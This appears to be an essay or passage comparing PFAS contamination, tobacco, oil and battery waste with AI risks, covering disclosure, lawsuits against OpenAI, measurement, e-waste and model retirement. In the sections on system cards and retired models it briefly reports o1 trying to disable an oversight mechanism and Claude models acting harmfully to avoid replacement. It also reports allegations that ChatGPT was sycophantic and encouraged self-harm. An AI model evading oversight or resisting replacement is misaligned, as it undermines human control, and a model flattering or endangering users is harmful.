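Some evidence was missing because the companies did not look for it. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* notes that 3M's researchers found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, and that DuPont learned early on that its plant could contaminate local drinking water. Neither discovery led to much further research. Outsiders had trouble doing that research because, until at least 1990, they could not buy PFOA with a radioactive label, which scientists use to trace a chemical through the body. Concealment can also delay new evidence, because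 few people will study a chemical they don't know is in their water.

### How a lawsuit paid for the missing study

In November 2004 DuPont agreed to a $107 million settlement with people in West Virginia and Ohio whose drinking water contained PFOA from its Washington Works plant. Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues (2009), in *The C8 Health Project*, describe how the two sides turned part of the money into research. The settlement awarded the residents $70 million, including $20 million that had to go to health and education projects. The parties later agreed to combine the payments with a health survey. Anyone who could document at least a year of exposure to the contaminated water received $150 for answering questions about their health and $250 more for giving blood.

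In 13 months, 69,030 people took part. Their average PFOA level was about 33 nanograms per millilitre, roughly six times the level earlier research had found in the American population. The organisers also had a second laboratory check some of the blood tests, which showed that the main laboratory's early results were about 30 percent too high. The main laboratory had to retest around 25,000 samples.

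The size of the study mattered because a small study can easily miss an increase in a rare disease. Suppose a disease strikes one person in a thousand over some period, and exposure doubles the risk. Among the 31 workers whose records DuPont's physician reviewed in 1978, the expected number of cases would rise from 0.03 to 0.06, so there would probably be none either way. Among 69,000 people, it would rise from 69 to 138. Chance alone typically moves a count of 69 up or down by about eight, so researchers would almost certainly notice the increase.

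The settlement also set up the C8 Science Panel, three epidemiologists whom both sides had chosen. They had to decide whether each disease had a "probable link" with PFOA, meaning that a connection among the residents was more likely than not. They used the survey and began studies of their own. *Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects* (Winquist, Lally and colleagues, 2013) describes one of these studies, in which researchers interviewed residents and plant workers between 2008 and 2011 and checked the diseases they reported against medical records.

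In 2011 and 2012 the panel announced probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. More than 3,500 people later received $670.7 million in total for their injuries. Yet as late as 2010 the three panel members had described the human evidence as sparse (Steenland, Fletcher and Savitz (2010), in *Epidemiologic Evidence on the Health Effects of Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)*). Earlier studies of people had been too small to detect much, according to Nicole (2013), in *PFOA and Cancer in a Highly Exposed Community*. If DuPont had published all its files in 1981, scientists would have had good reason to start a large study, but they would still have had to carry it out.

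The panel's findings are open to challenge. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, a 2025 paper, argues that newer research casts doubt on the links with kidney cancer and thyroid disease. The panel's standard also allows for some mistakes. If each of the six links were only 60 percent likely, two or three of them would probably be wrong, although the panel may have been much surer about some. The panel also answered a legal question about one community, and most people have far less PFOA in their blood than that community did.

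### What AI developers publish

AI developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found, including some unflattering results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes OpenAI's card for o1, which says the model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5 percent of tests that led it to believe it would be shut down. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also published an account of the overly flattering GPT-4o update, including what its tests had missed. The DuPont documents contain no comparable disclosures, and the worst results in them stayed confidential.

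A company still chooses what evidence goes into its system card. The California report cites a 2024 index that scored the major developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 31 percent on what they do to reduce risks and 15 percent on what happens once people use their models. These scores are two years old, but the second covers the kind of information that would reveal delayed harm. Even a thorough test before release can't show how a year of conversations affects the user.

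Some developers publish studies of how people use their models. The California report mentions Anthropic's Economic Index, which found that use of Claude was concentrated in software development and technical writing. Such studies are useful for measuring exposure, but they don't measure its effects. The same is true of OpenAI's statement to reporters that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average also doesn't rule out heavy use by some teenagers, since it would be 14.5 minutes if 95 percent of them spent 10 minutes a day and the other 5 percent spent 100.

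The California report uses the histories of tobacco and oil to argue that companies should not be the only source of evidence about their own products. From 1954 American tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while their private research confirmed that smoking was dangerous. In 1966 the government required a single line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous", which the companies had lobbied for instead of a stronger warning. In 1998 they settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

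Oil companies had sound evidence of global warming when its harm had hardly begun. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later made projections of warming that proved fairly accurate, but in public the company called such projections speculative. The California report concludes that independent experts should check what companies claim, and that the law should protect employees who disclose wrongdoing. It also credits many AI companies with publishing safety frameworks and calling for transparency.

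AI companies may have different motives, as the report cautions, but its recommendation doesn't depend on bad motives. DuPont's physician may well have believed that the wider normal range was correct. An outside expert with access to both laboratories' results could still have disagreed.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several American states now allege that OpenAI has concealed evidence. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Office of the Attorney General accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. This is the closest parallel to the case against DuPont.

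On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI failed to disclose known risks adequately. According to Levy, Arizona's suit adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents.

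The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and there are far fewer of them than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

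OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It admits that no system is perfect and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. This addresses the claim that OpenAI does too little about the risks, but a case about concealment depends on what the company knew and when, which remains unsettled.

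The complaints are allegations and don't establish that OpenAI hid anything. But lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, as Bilott's did, so these may eventually provide better evidence either way. Most of the harms the states describe also happen quickly. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the conversation can be read the same day. Such cases are hard to detect mainly because the conversations are private and the company has far more of them than anyone else.

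Florida's suit alleges one slower harm, that "users have lost critical thinking skills", according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. OpenAI's files might contain a study of this, but an independent researcher could test the claim without them.

Outside auditors might find problems before a court does. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise is part of an accord signed in September, and the accord's commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks,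 2026, *AISN #83*).

An outside auditor is better than a company examining only itself, but how much better depends on who pays the auditor, what records the auditor can see and whether the findings become public. The California report favors evaluators with no commercial ties to the developer, a standard that an auditor hired by the company can't fully meet. The controls described in the announcement also mostly concern how models behave, for instance whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor could review them well without examining how chatbots affect teenagers.

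### How harm changes with the dose

In a 1980 memo, DuPont and 3M said that almost every chemical, even water, is poisonous at some dose, and compared the toxicity of C8 to that of table salt. The general point is correct, but applying it to a chemical requires knowing how much of it people are getting and how its effects vary with dose.

Researchers can usually measure that relation only at high doses, in laboratory animals or heavily exposed workers, and have to guess what happens at low ones. Under the linear no-threshold model, every dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size:

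extra risk = b × D

Under a threshold model, small doses do nothing:

extra risk = 0 if D is at most T, and b × (D − T) if D is larger

Here D is the dose, T is the threshold, and b measures how steeply the risk rises.

Suppose a study finds 10 percentage points of extra risk at a dose of 100, and a million people receive a dose of 1. If there is no threshold, each of them has an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points, and about 1,000 will fall ill as a result. If there is a threshold at 10, none will. Both models fit the study. A study of people who receive the low dose could settle the matter, but if one person in ten gets the disease anyway, it would need about 1.4 million exposed people and as many unexposed ones to have an 80 percent chance of finding the effect. Regulators therefore have to choose a model before there is enough evidence to tell which is right.

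Regulators often make different choices about the same evidence. New Jersey based its drinking water limit for PFOS on signs that the chemical weakens the immune system. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* reports that the EPA knew about this effect but declined to use it for its advisory, partly because nobody had confirmed it in animals at low doses. Minnesota accounted for the effect by adding a safety factor of three.

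### Bogen's argument from environmental health

Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* takes its main lesson from disputes of this kind. By the 1970s, better instruments could detect chemicals at a few parts per billion, and scientists were beginning to suspect that small doses might cause cancer. American agencies estimated very different risks from the same studies because they started from different assumptions. A 1958 law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, at any dose, and officials invoked it against artificial sweeteners based on rat studies. One of those sweeteners, saccharin, later became one of the four false alarms on Hansen and Tickner's list.

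In 1983 the National Research Council tried to bring some order to risk assessment with a report known as the Red Book. It divided the process into four stages, which also help show what is missing for AI.

| Stage | Question | PFOA in the Ohio Valley | Chatbots and teenagers' mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause this harm? | Animal experiments, then studies of residents | Lawsuits and reported cases |
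| Dose-response | How does the harm change with the amount? | Comparison of people with higher and lower exposure | No agreed measure of dose |
| Exposure assessment | How much do people get? | Blood tests | Records of use, mostly held by companies |
| Risk characterisation | How much harm is there in total, and how certain is it? | An estimate from the first three stages | Little basis for an estimate yet |

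The Red Book also separated risk assessment, which covers these four stages, from risk management, which is deciding what to do. Without that separation, officials may adjust the science to suit a policy, or present a political choice as if the science required it. Bogen sees the same danger when a developer chooses the tests for its own model, interprets the results and declares the model fit for release.

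Bogen argues that AI companies will set the assumptions behind such tests by default, since they know their systems best, unless people who represent the public develop their own expertise. Bogen also wants more attention to harms that build up from small effects. A hiring program that always ranks certain candidates slightly lower may do as much damage as one that openly rejects people, and it is harder to notice. A candidate who gets nine interviews from a hundred applications instead of ten is unlikely to suspect anything, but across 100,000 applications the same reduction means about 1,000 fewer interviews.

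The hiring example is persuasive, but it also shows that such a harm can be detected in much less than decades. An auditor with access to the program could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's sex or race, and compare the rankings within a day. Detection is slow because auditors lack access, not because the harm takes years to appear, as a biological harm can. Bogen's broader claim, that AI is repeating something like the PFAS history, has less support, because that history shows how a company might hide a cumulative harm but not whether AI is causing one.

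Bogen does not expect better measurement to end political disputes. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, complained that risk assessment was an attempt at precision where precision was impossible, and that endless refinement could become an excuse for delay. Peter Sandman, an expert on communicating risk, warned that people stop trusting officials who ignore public outrage because the calculated hazard is low. Bogen thinks both had a point, but adds that outrage without evidence can draw attention away from better-documented harms.

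Science and policy have not stayed very separate either. Radiation rules in the United States have long assumed that there is no safe threshold. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed that assumption and kept it. In May 2025 the president issued an executive order that, without citing new evidence, directed the commission to reconsider the assumption and adopt fixed limits instead. If a president can do this to a model that experts have reviewed for decades, the young science of AI measurement will be even more vulnerable to political pressure.

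Bogen concedes that AI differs from chemicals and radiation in several ways. The number of chemicals to regulate is more or less finite, and the physics of radiation doesn't change. Developers, however, keep releasing new AI models, and a small adjustment can alter how safe a model is. Many AI systems also produce text and images, so restricting them raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not. Bogen thinks these differences rule out copying the regulations wholesale, but not learning from the disputes over method.

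The first of these differences may be more serious than the essay suggests. The C8 panel took about seven years to reach its conclusions, and PFOA stayed the same molecule throughout. A chatbot would go through several generations during a study that long.

### What is a dose of AI?

Hours of use are the easiest measure of a dose of AI to collect, but a useful measure would have to record what the person was doing and which model they were using. An hour spent checking spreadsheet formulas is a different exposure from an hour spent discussing suicide with a chatbot that agrees with everything. For a harm such as losing a skill, the relevant dose may be the share of the work that people hand over. A programmer who lets AI write everything and one who uses it only to look up commands could easily spend the same number of hours on it.

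Blood tests gave the C8 researchers an objective measure of exposure even when people could not remember how much water they had drunk. PFOA stays in the body for years, so a sample also reflects past exposure. AI use leaves no such record in the body. Researchers have to rely on what people remember or on the company's logs, so secrecy can delay the research itself as well as the release of its results.

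Heavier use may also be correlated with harm without causing it. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, the heaviest users will tend to be lonely even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness, or reduce it. Epidemiologists face the same problem with chemicals, but illness doesn't usually lead people to drink contaminated water. The best solution is to assign exposure at random, which researchers can ethically do with AI tools that people expect to help, but could not have done with PFOA.

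### Three trials of AI tutors

Nearly all Americans have PFAS in their blood, so researchers have almost no unexposed people to compare them with. Many classrooms still don't use a given AI tool, so researchers can compare them with classrooms that do. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026.

| Place | What students received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Mathematics scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
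| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without one |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to an AI tutor in their course | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely students' results are spread. If the results follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 moves one from the middle to about the 36th. Both effects are large for education. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates its result with more than a year of typical progress and reports that stronger students gained the most. The company was testing its own group's product, so an independent replication would be useful.

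*One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low (2026), reports that the Tennessee students seldom used the tutor. Low use shrinks the average effect. If one student in ten uses a tutor and gains 0.3 standard deviations, while the others gain nothing, the average gain is 0.03 standard deviations. The trial is good evidence that offering this tutor to a school achieves little, but weak evidence about what it does for a student who uses it regularly.

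*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same university course. The lower grades it found are worrying, although 30 instructors is a fairly small number and differences between them could affect the estimate. A lower grade is also not quite the same as a lost ability. Still, the harm was visible by the end of the course rather than a generation later.

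The three results don't have to conflict, because the students, the tutors and the way people used the tutors all differed. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may have kept students from just asking for answers. If so, "AI in education" is too broad an exposure to have a single dose-response curve. A Florida court that wanted to know whether chatbots damage critical thinking would learn more from a trial that gave students a common chatbot for a term and then tested their reasoning without it.

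### Doctors who stop using AI

A 2025 study of colonoscopy came close to testing for lost skill directly. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

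Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients, and afterwards in 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop can't be explained by beginners failing to learn. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, since it had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software. Other changes over the winter could have contributed. The centres recorded many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even when the doctors used AI in that period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is below the original rate. The software is meant to raise detection, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions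 had changed as well.

For a better test, researchers would introduce the software at randomly chosen hospitals and compare their doctors' unaided results with those at hospitals still waiting for it. They could then remove the software for a few months to see whether the doctors recovered and how long the effect lasted, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show. The Polish result is a good reason to run such a trial soon, while some hospitals still don't have the software.

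### Effects that trials can't reach

Trials work best for effects that are common, appear within months and are limited to the person using the tool. If none of 1,000 students in a trial suffers a particular harm, the researchers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 3 in 1,000. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would almost certainly not appear in such a trial, yet it would affect 1,000 people among 100 million users. For harms like these, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system for reporting adverse events after release.

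Slow effects are hard to study for a different reason. A trial could follow children for ten years, but researchers would struggle to keep the comparison group away from AI for that long. Students in a class without an official AI tutor can already use a chatbot at home, and if they do, the trial measures only the effect of adding another AI tool. By the time the results came in, few people would still be using the software that was tested. Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring an early sign of trouble, such as a drop in unaided test scores, if they have good reason to think it predicts the later harm.

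Randomization also fails when one person's use of AI affects everyone else. If AI makes it harder to tell whether a photograph is genuine, people who never use it are affected too. The California report similarly contrasts AI with seat belts and tobacco, noting that people can reduce their own risk by buckling up or not smoking but can't opt out of AI's effects on society. Even if a trial shows that students with a tutor write better job applications, it can't show what happens to hiring when every applicant has one. An employer who receives a thousand polished letters may stop reading letters altogether.

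## Battery disposal and the end of life of AI hardware and models

The hazards of batteries were known without a study like the one of 69,000 residents that showed what PFOA does to people. Physicians have known since antiquity that lead is poisonous, and engineers knew that a lithium-ion cell stores a lot of energy next to a flammable liquid. The hazard also stays inside an object that someone can count, label and send back, and it mostly becomes a problem when the owner discards the object. The main difficulty has been deciding who pays for safe disposal.

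Some batteries do harm long before they are discarded. In June 2024, finished lithium batteries exploded at the Aricell factory in Hwaseong, South Korea, while workers were inspecting and packing them, and 23 people died. Jung (2026), in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*, reports that the court blamed the company for failing to deal with the risk of explosion.

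### Lead and lithium

Lead-acid batteries start most petrol and diesel cars. American recyclers recover about 99 percent of them, by the battery industry's own count. A used battery is mostly lead, which melts at a low temperature and can go straight into a new battery, so scrap dealers pay for it. Many shops also charge a deposit that customers get back when they return the old battery.

The same scrap value attracts people who cannot recycle batteries safely. They break open the case, pour the acid on the ground and melt the lead over a fire. In Thiaroye-sur-Mer, a district of Dakar in Senegal, 18 children died between November 2007 and March 2008, probably of lead poisoning from this kind of work. In 2020 UNICEF and the environmental group Pure Earth estimated that up to 800 million children, about one in three, had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. They listed unsafe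 battery recycling as a leading source, but could not say how much of the lead came from it.

Licensed plants can pollute too. California officials blame the Exide battery smelter near Los Angeles, which closed in 2015, for lead in the soil of thousands of nearby properties. A high recycling rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a smelter that recovers 98 of every 100 kilograms of lead may still release the other two into nearby gardens.

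Most of the problems with disposing of lithium-ion batteries come from fire. People throw phones and vapes into ordinary rubbish, and a compactor crushes them. The damaged cell heats up, which sets off chemical reactions that release more heat, a process called thermal runaway. Chemistry World's *As battery demand grows, recycling needs to capture more* adds that dumped batteries can also ignite in landfills and release toxic compounds. In 2024 Material Focus, a British recycling nonprofit, reported more than 1,200 battery fires in a year in the country's bin lorries and waste sites, up from about 700 in 2022. These counts are rough because the fire often destroys the evidence of what started it.

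Recycling lithium batteries pays less well than recycling lead. Batteries International cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that lithium recycling has risen from 4 percent in 2015 to around 20 percent. The rate depends heavily on what else is in the battery, and as batteries get cheaper to make, they become less worth recycling. In Greater China, recyclers handled about 45 percent of discarded batteries containing nickel and cobalt but only 12 percent of lithium iron phosphate ones, which contain neither, according to S&P Global (2026). Lithium iron phosphate made up over 55 percent of the electric-vehicle batteries that went into use in 2025, according to IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

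### Making the producer pay

Extended producer responsibility is meant for products like these, which nobody will collect for the scrap value alone. Under the EU's Battery Regulation, producers register in each country where they sell and pay for collecting, transporting and treating the waste, alone or through a joint organisation. Owners can hand in old batteries for free. The regulation also sets targets that rise over time.

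| Target | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of portable batteries | 63% by the end of 2027 | 73% by the end of 2030 |
| Collection of batteries from e-bikes and scooters | 51% by the end of 2028 | 61% by the end of 2031 |
| Share of a lithium battery's weight that recyclers must recover | 65% by the end of 2025 | 70% by the end of 2030 |
| Recovery of lithium | 50% by the end of 2027 | 80% by the end of 2031 |
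| Recovery of cobalt, copper, lead and nickel | 90% by the end of 2027 | 95% by the end of 2031 |

The recovery targets apply only to batteries that reach a recycler. If people hand in 73 percent of portable batteries and recyclers recover 80 percent of the lithium in those, about 58 percent of the lithium in all portable batteries is recovered. Car batteries have no collection percentage because producers have to take back all of them.

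Long-lasting batteries can make a good collection system look bad, because regulators compare the weight collected with recent sales. If every battery came back after exactly six years and sales doubled in that time, the official collection rate would be only around 60 percent, even though no batteries had been dumped. Long battery life could also make it harder to meet the EU's requirement that new batteries contain recycled metal. BEST Magazine's *IEA battery recycling demand seen increasing 4.5% by 2030* reports the International Energy Agency's warning that recyclers may run short of old batteries if cars last longer than expected, which would give an advantage to countries with more old batteries, such as China.

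Exports are a bigger gap in the system. When a dealer ships a used electric car out of Europe, its battery may reach the end of its life in a country with no collection scheme. Auto Recycling World's *Global battery recycling volumes to rise sharply after 2030*, which presents forecasts by the consultancy Circular Energy Storage, gives exports as the main reason Europe and the United States will have relatively few old batteries to recycle.

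### The car batteries that have not arrived

*The rise of electric cars could leave us with a big battery* (Gardiner, 2017) reported a forecast of 11 million tonnes of spent lithium-ion batteries between 2017 and 2030. The forecast came from the head of Li-Cycle, a recycling start-up with an obvious interest in a high figure. *Millions of electric car batteries will retire in the next decade* (Lim, 2021) cited an estimate of more than 12 million tons by 2030.

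In newer forecasts, most of this waste comes later. IEA's *Battery Circularity*, a 2026 study with the European Patent Office, forecasts that about 1.2 million electric-vehicle batteries will wear out in 2030 and 14 million in 2040. At half a tonne each, the weight Gardiner used, 1.2 million batteries weigh 0.6 million tonnes. Even if that many had worn out every year from 2017 to 2030, the total would be 8.4 million tonnes, and the real number in the early years was far smaller. At 250 kilograms per car, the weight the University of Birmingham (2019) calculated for cars sold in 2017, the total would be 4.2 million tonnes.

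S&P Global finds that old batteries are reaching recyclers later, more gradually and in smaller amounts than the industry had planned for, which may leave recycling plants underused. One reason is that batteries last longer than people expected (The Driven, 2024). Resource Recycling (2025) cites a finding that electric cars could stay in service for up to 20 years. Sales of electric cars have also grown more slowly than forecasters assumed, and some old batteries are reused to store power for buildings or the grid.

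The newer estimates still differ. S&P Global expects 330 gigawatt-hours of used lithium-ion batteries in 2030, whereas 1.2 million car batteries of 60 kilowatt-hours each would hold only 72 gigawatt-hours. Part of the gap may come from counting different kinds of battery. China may also be well ahead of other countries in retiring vehicle batteries. The World Economic Forum's *Why recycling EV batteries is an industrial opportunity, not a waste challenge* (2026) cites an estimate of 820,000 tons of retired vehicle batteries there by the end of 2026.

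The early warnings therefore identified a real hazard but got its date wrong. The waste is still coming, since the electric-vehicle batteries that entered use in 2025 had about 26 times the capacity of the lithium-ion batteries that reached the end of their lives that year. But a government that had acted on the 2017 forecast would have paid for recycling plants with little to recycle. Anyone who uses batteries as an analogy for AI should be at least as cautious about dates, since battery forecasters got theirs wrong even with sales figures and known chemistry to work with.

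### How much waste do AI servers make?

Electronic waste is a direct side effect of AI rather than an analogy for one, because AI runs on servers that owners eventually throw away. In the most widely cited estimate, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, Peng Wang and colleagues predicted that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030, according to Scimex's *Generative AI could create 1,000 times more e-waste by 2030*. Physics World's *Generative AI has an electronic waste problem, researchers warn* reports that they started from the computing that language models would need and converted it into equipment. Batteries account for 0.5 million of the 5 million tonnes, according to Green Career's *E-waste warning in AI explosion*.

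In February 2026 the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao published a much lower estimate of AI e-waste (summarised in VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste*, 2026). He based it on the number of AI servers that manufacturers could build. According to Daoud's *Study cuts projected AI server e-waste by 90%* (2026), the chipmaker TSMC's capacity to package advanced chips limits that number. De Vries-Gao also assumed that servers last longer, and did not count every server that runs some AI as an AI server.

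| | Wang and colleagues, fastest growth | De Vries-Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Demand for computing | Supply of AI chips |
| Life of a server | 3 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Waste in 2030 | 2.5 million tonnes | 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes |
| Share of all electronic waste in 2030 | About 3% | 0.2% to 0.3% |

The yearly figure attributed to Wang and colleagues comes from IET's *Generative AI technology is creating a growing e-waste problem, study warns*. The shares are based on a projection, cited in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), of 82 million tonnes of electronic waste worldwide in 2030.

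De Vries-Gao's method seems better, because companies can't discard more servers than manufacturers were able to build. In 2024 it was less obvious that the older estimate was too high, and Shaolei Ren, an outside engineer, told Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste* that the estimate used the best public data. *E-Waste-Bench* still cited the older estimate in November 2026, nine months after De Vries-Gao's came out. But both estimates are modelled rather than measured, because the companies that run data centres don't publish how many AI servers they own or how often they replace them.

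The length of a server's life matters so much because the industry is growing fast. If every server lasts L years, the waste in year t is whatever companies bought L years before:

W(t) = P(t − L)

In a simple model where the weight of servers purchased grows by a factor of g each year, keeping servers for one more year divides the weight of waste in any given year by g. *E-Waste-Bench* reports Wang and colleagues' finding that one extra year would avoid 62 percent of the waste, which in this model corresponds to purchases growing about 2.6-fold a year. However, most of the "avoided" waste in the model appears a year later, after the forecast has ended.

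The harm also depends on where the servers go. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a European waste handler that reused or recycled 81 percent of the servers it collected, by weight. That figure probably reflects steel and other bulk metals more than the scarce ones, which are costly to extract by hand. Some operators shred working equipment to protect the data on it. Worldwide, only 22.3 percent of electronic waste was documented as sent for recycling in 2022. Some of the rest goes to informal recyclers, who face similar dangers to people who melt lead in their yards.

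### The fire in Daejeon

Data centres keep batteries to run the servers during a power cut until the generators start. On September 26, 2025, such batteries caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a South Korean government data centre that housed ordinary public services, not AI. The fire affected 96 core systems and 647 services, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*.

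The batteries dated from 2012 and 2013 and were past their recommended life of ten years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*. The supplier had recommended replacing them, but the government didn't do so for more than a year, according to the same newspaper's *Police Deploy Lithium Battery Investigators*. The centre had recognised the risk after a fire at another data centre in 2022 and had decided to move its batteries from the server rooms to the basement.

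The fire started during that move. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), on the findings of the state's Board of Audit and Inspection, reports that the contractors illegally subcontracted the work to two firms not registered to do it. Those firms took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends, and the auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that five months earlier an official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, staff asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment.

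Restoring everything took 95 days. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, almost six times the centre's own estimate. A year after the fire, the centre had separated the batteries from the servers, but backup arrangements for 97 major systems will not be complete until 2028, according to Edaily's *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (2026).

An AI data centre with old batteries and careless contractors could burn in the same way. The fire is evidence about maintenance, though, not about AI, and more battery research would hardly have helped. The people in charge knew what to do and had begun to do it, but they lacked proper supervision of the work and a second copy of the systems elsewhere.

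### PFAS in data centres

AI hardware also has a direct connection to PFAS, because chipmakers use them in manufacturing and some cables and server parts are coated with them. Some data centres cool servers by immersing them in fluorinated liquids. In Air Quality News' *Hidden impact*, the marine biologist Jennifer Brandon describes these liquids as PFAS or mostly PFAS. Immersion saves water, and Brandon says it would take a thorough study to establish which kind of cooling does less damage. Many liquid-cooled AI servers instead pump a mixture of water and glycol past the chips.

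Campaigners infer from these uses that PFAS escape from data centres. This is plausible, since liquids leak and old equipment has to be disposed of, but hardly anyone has tested the air or water nearby. In Gizmodo's *Environmentalists Warn About AI Data Centers and ‘Forever Chemicals’*, an attorney at Earthjustice, one of the environmental groups giving the warning, calls the issue "dangerously understudied". Some American factories have to report releases of certain PFAS, so Gizmodo's statement that companies don't have to tell the EPA which PFAS they use or discard is slightly too broad.

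In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would speed up its review of new chemicals for data-centre projects. It told Gizmodo that these chemicals would move up the queue but still get the same scrutiny. Critics doubt this, because the agency's head had also promised to "get out of the way". Researchers could settle much of the argument about emissions by sampling water and air around a few dozen sites, ideally both before and after the data centres open.

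### Retired models

Retiring a hosted model leaves no toxic residue, but customers often complain about losing it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after protests. OpenAI announced the model's final removal in late January 2026, about two weeks before it took effect.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models. One of its reasons was safety, because in some tests Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced. The company did not promise to keep old models running, so customers whose products depend on a retired model still have to switch.

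These commitments are nearly the opposite of a battery take-back scheme, in which the producer collects the old product to destroy it. Keeping the weights is cheap and lets the company bring a model back for researchers who want to repeat a study, but it also leaves the company with one more file to protect from thieves. The commitments are voluntary and would end if the company closed, whereas regulators can require a battery producer to set money aside in case it goes bankrupt.

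### Agents that keep their keys

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as reading email or updating a database. It needs credentials, the digital keys that let a program into an account. If a company tries out an agent and then forgets about it, the keys may keep working. Anyone who finds them can then get into the accounts, even if the model behind the agent no longer exists.

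Forgotten keys were common before AI agents. The security company GitGuardian reported in 2025 that 70 percent of the working keys it had found in public code in 2022 were still valid. The damage could resemble that of an attack in August 2025, when thieves obtained the keys of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records, and copied data from hundreds of companies. Drift was still in use, but an abandoned agent's keys would have worked just as well and probably attracted less notice.

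Access keys that still work after an AI agent is retired are the AI waste most like a discarded battery. The hazard is discrete and well understood, and it outlasts the product's usefulness. Keys are much easier to deal with than batteries in a landfill, though, because companies can cancel them all at once, as those involved did when the Drift theft came to light. A company can also issue keys that expire after a few hours unless they are renewed. The duty to clean up would fall mainly on the company that set up the agent, because the model's developer usually doesn't know which keys its customers have issued.

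### Code that nobody maintains

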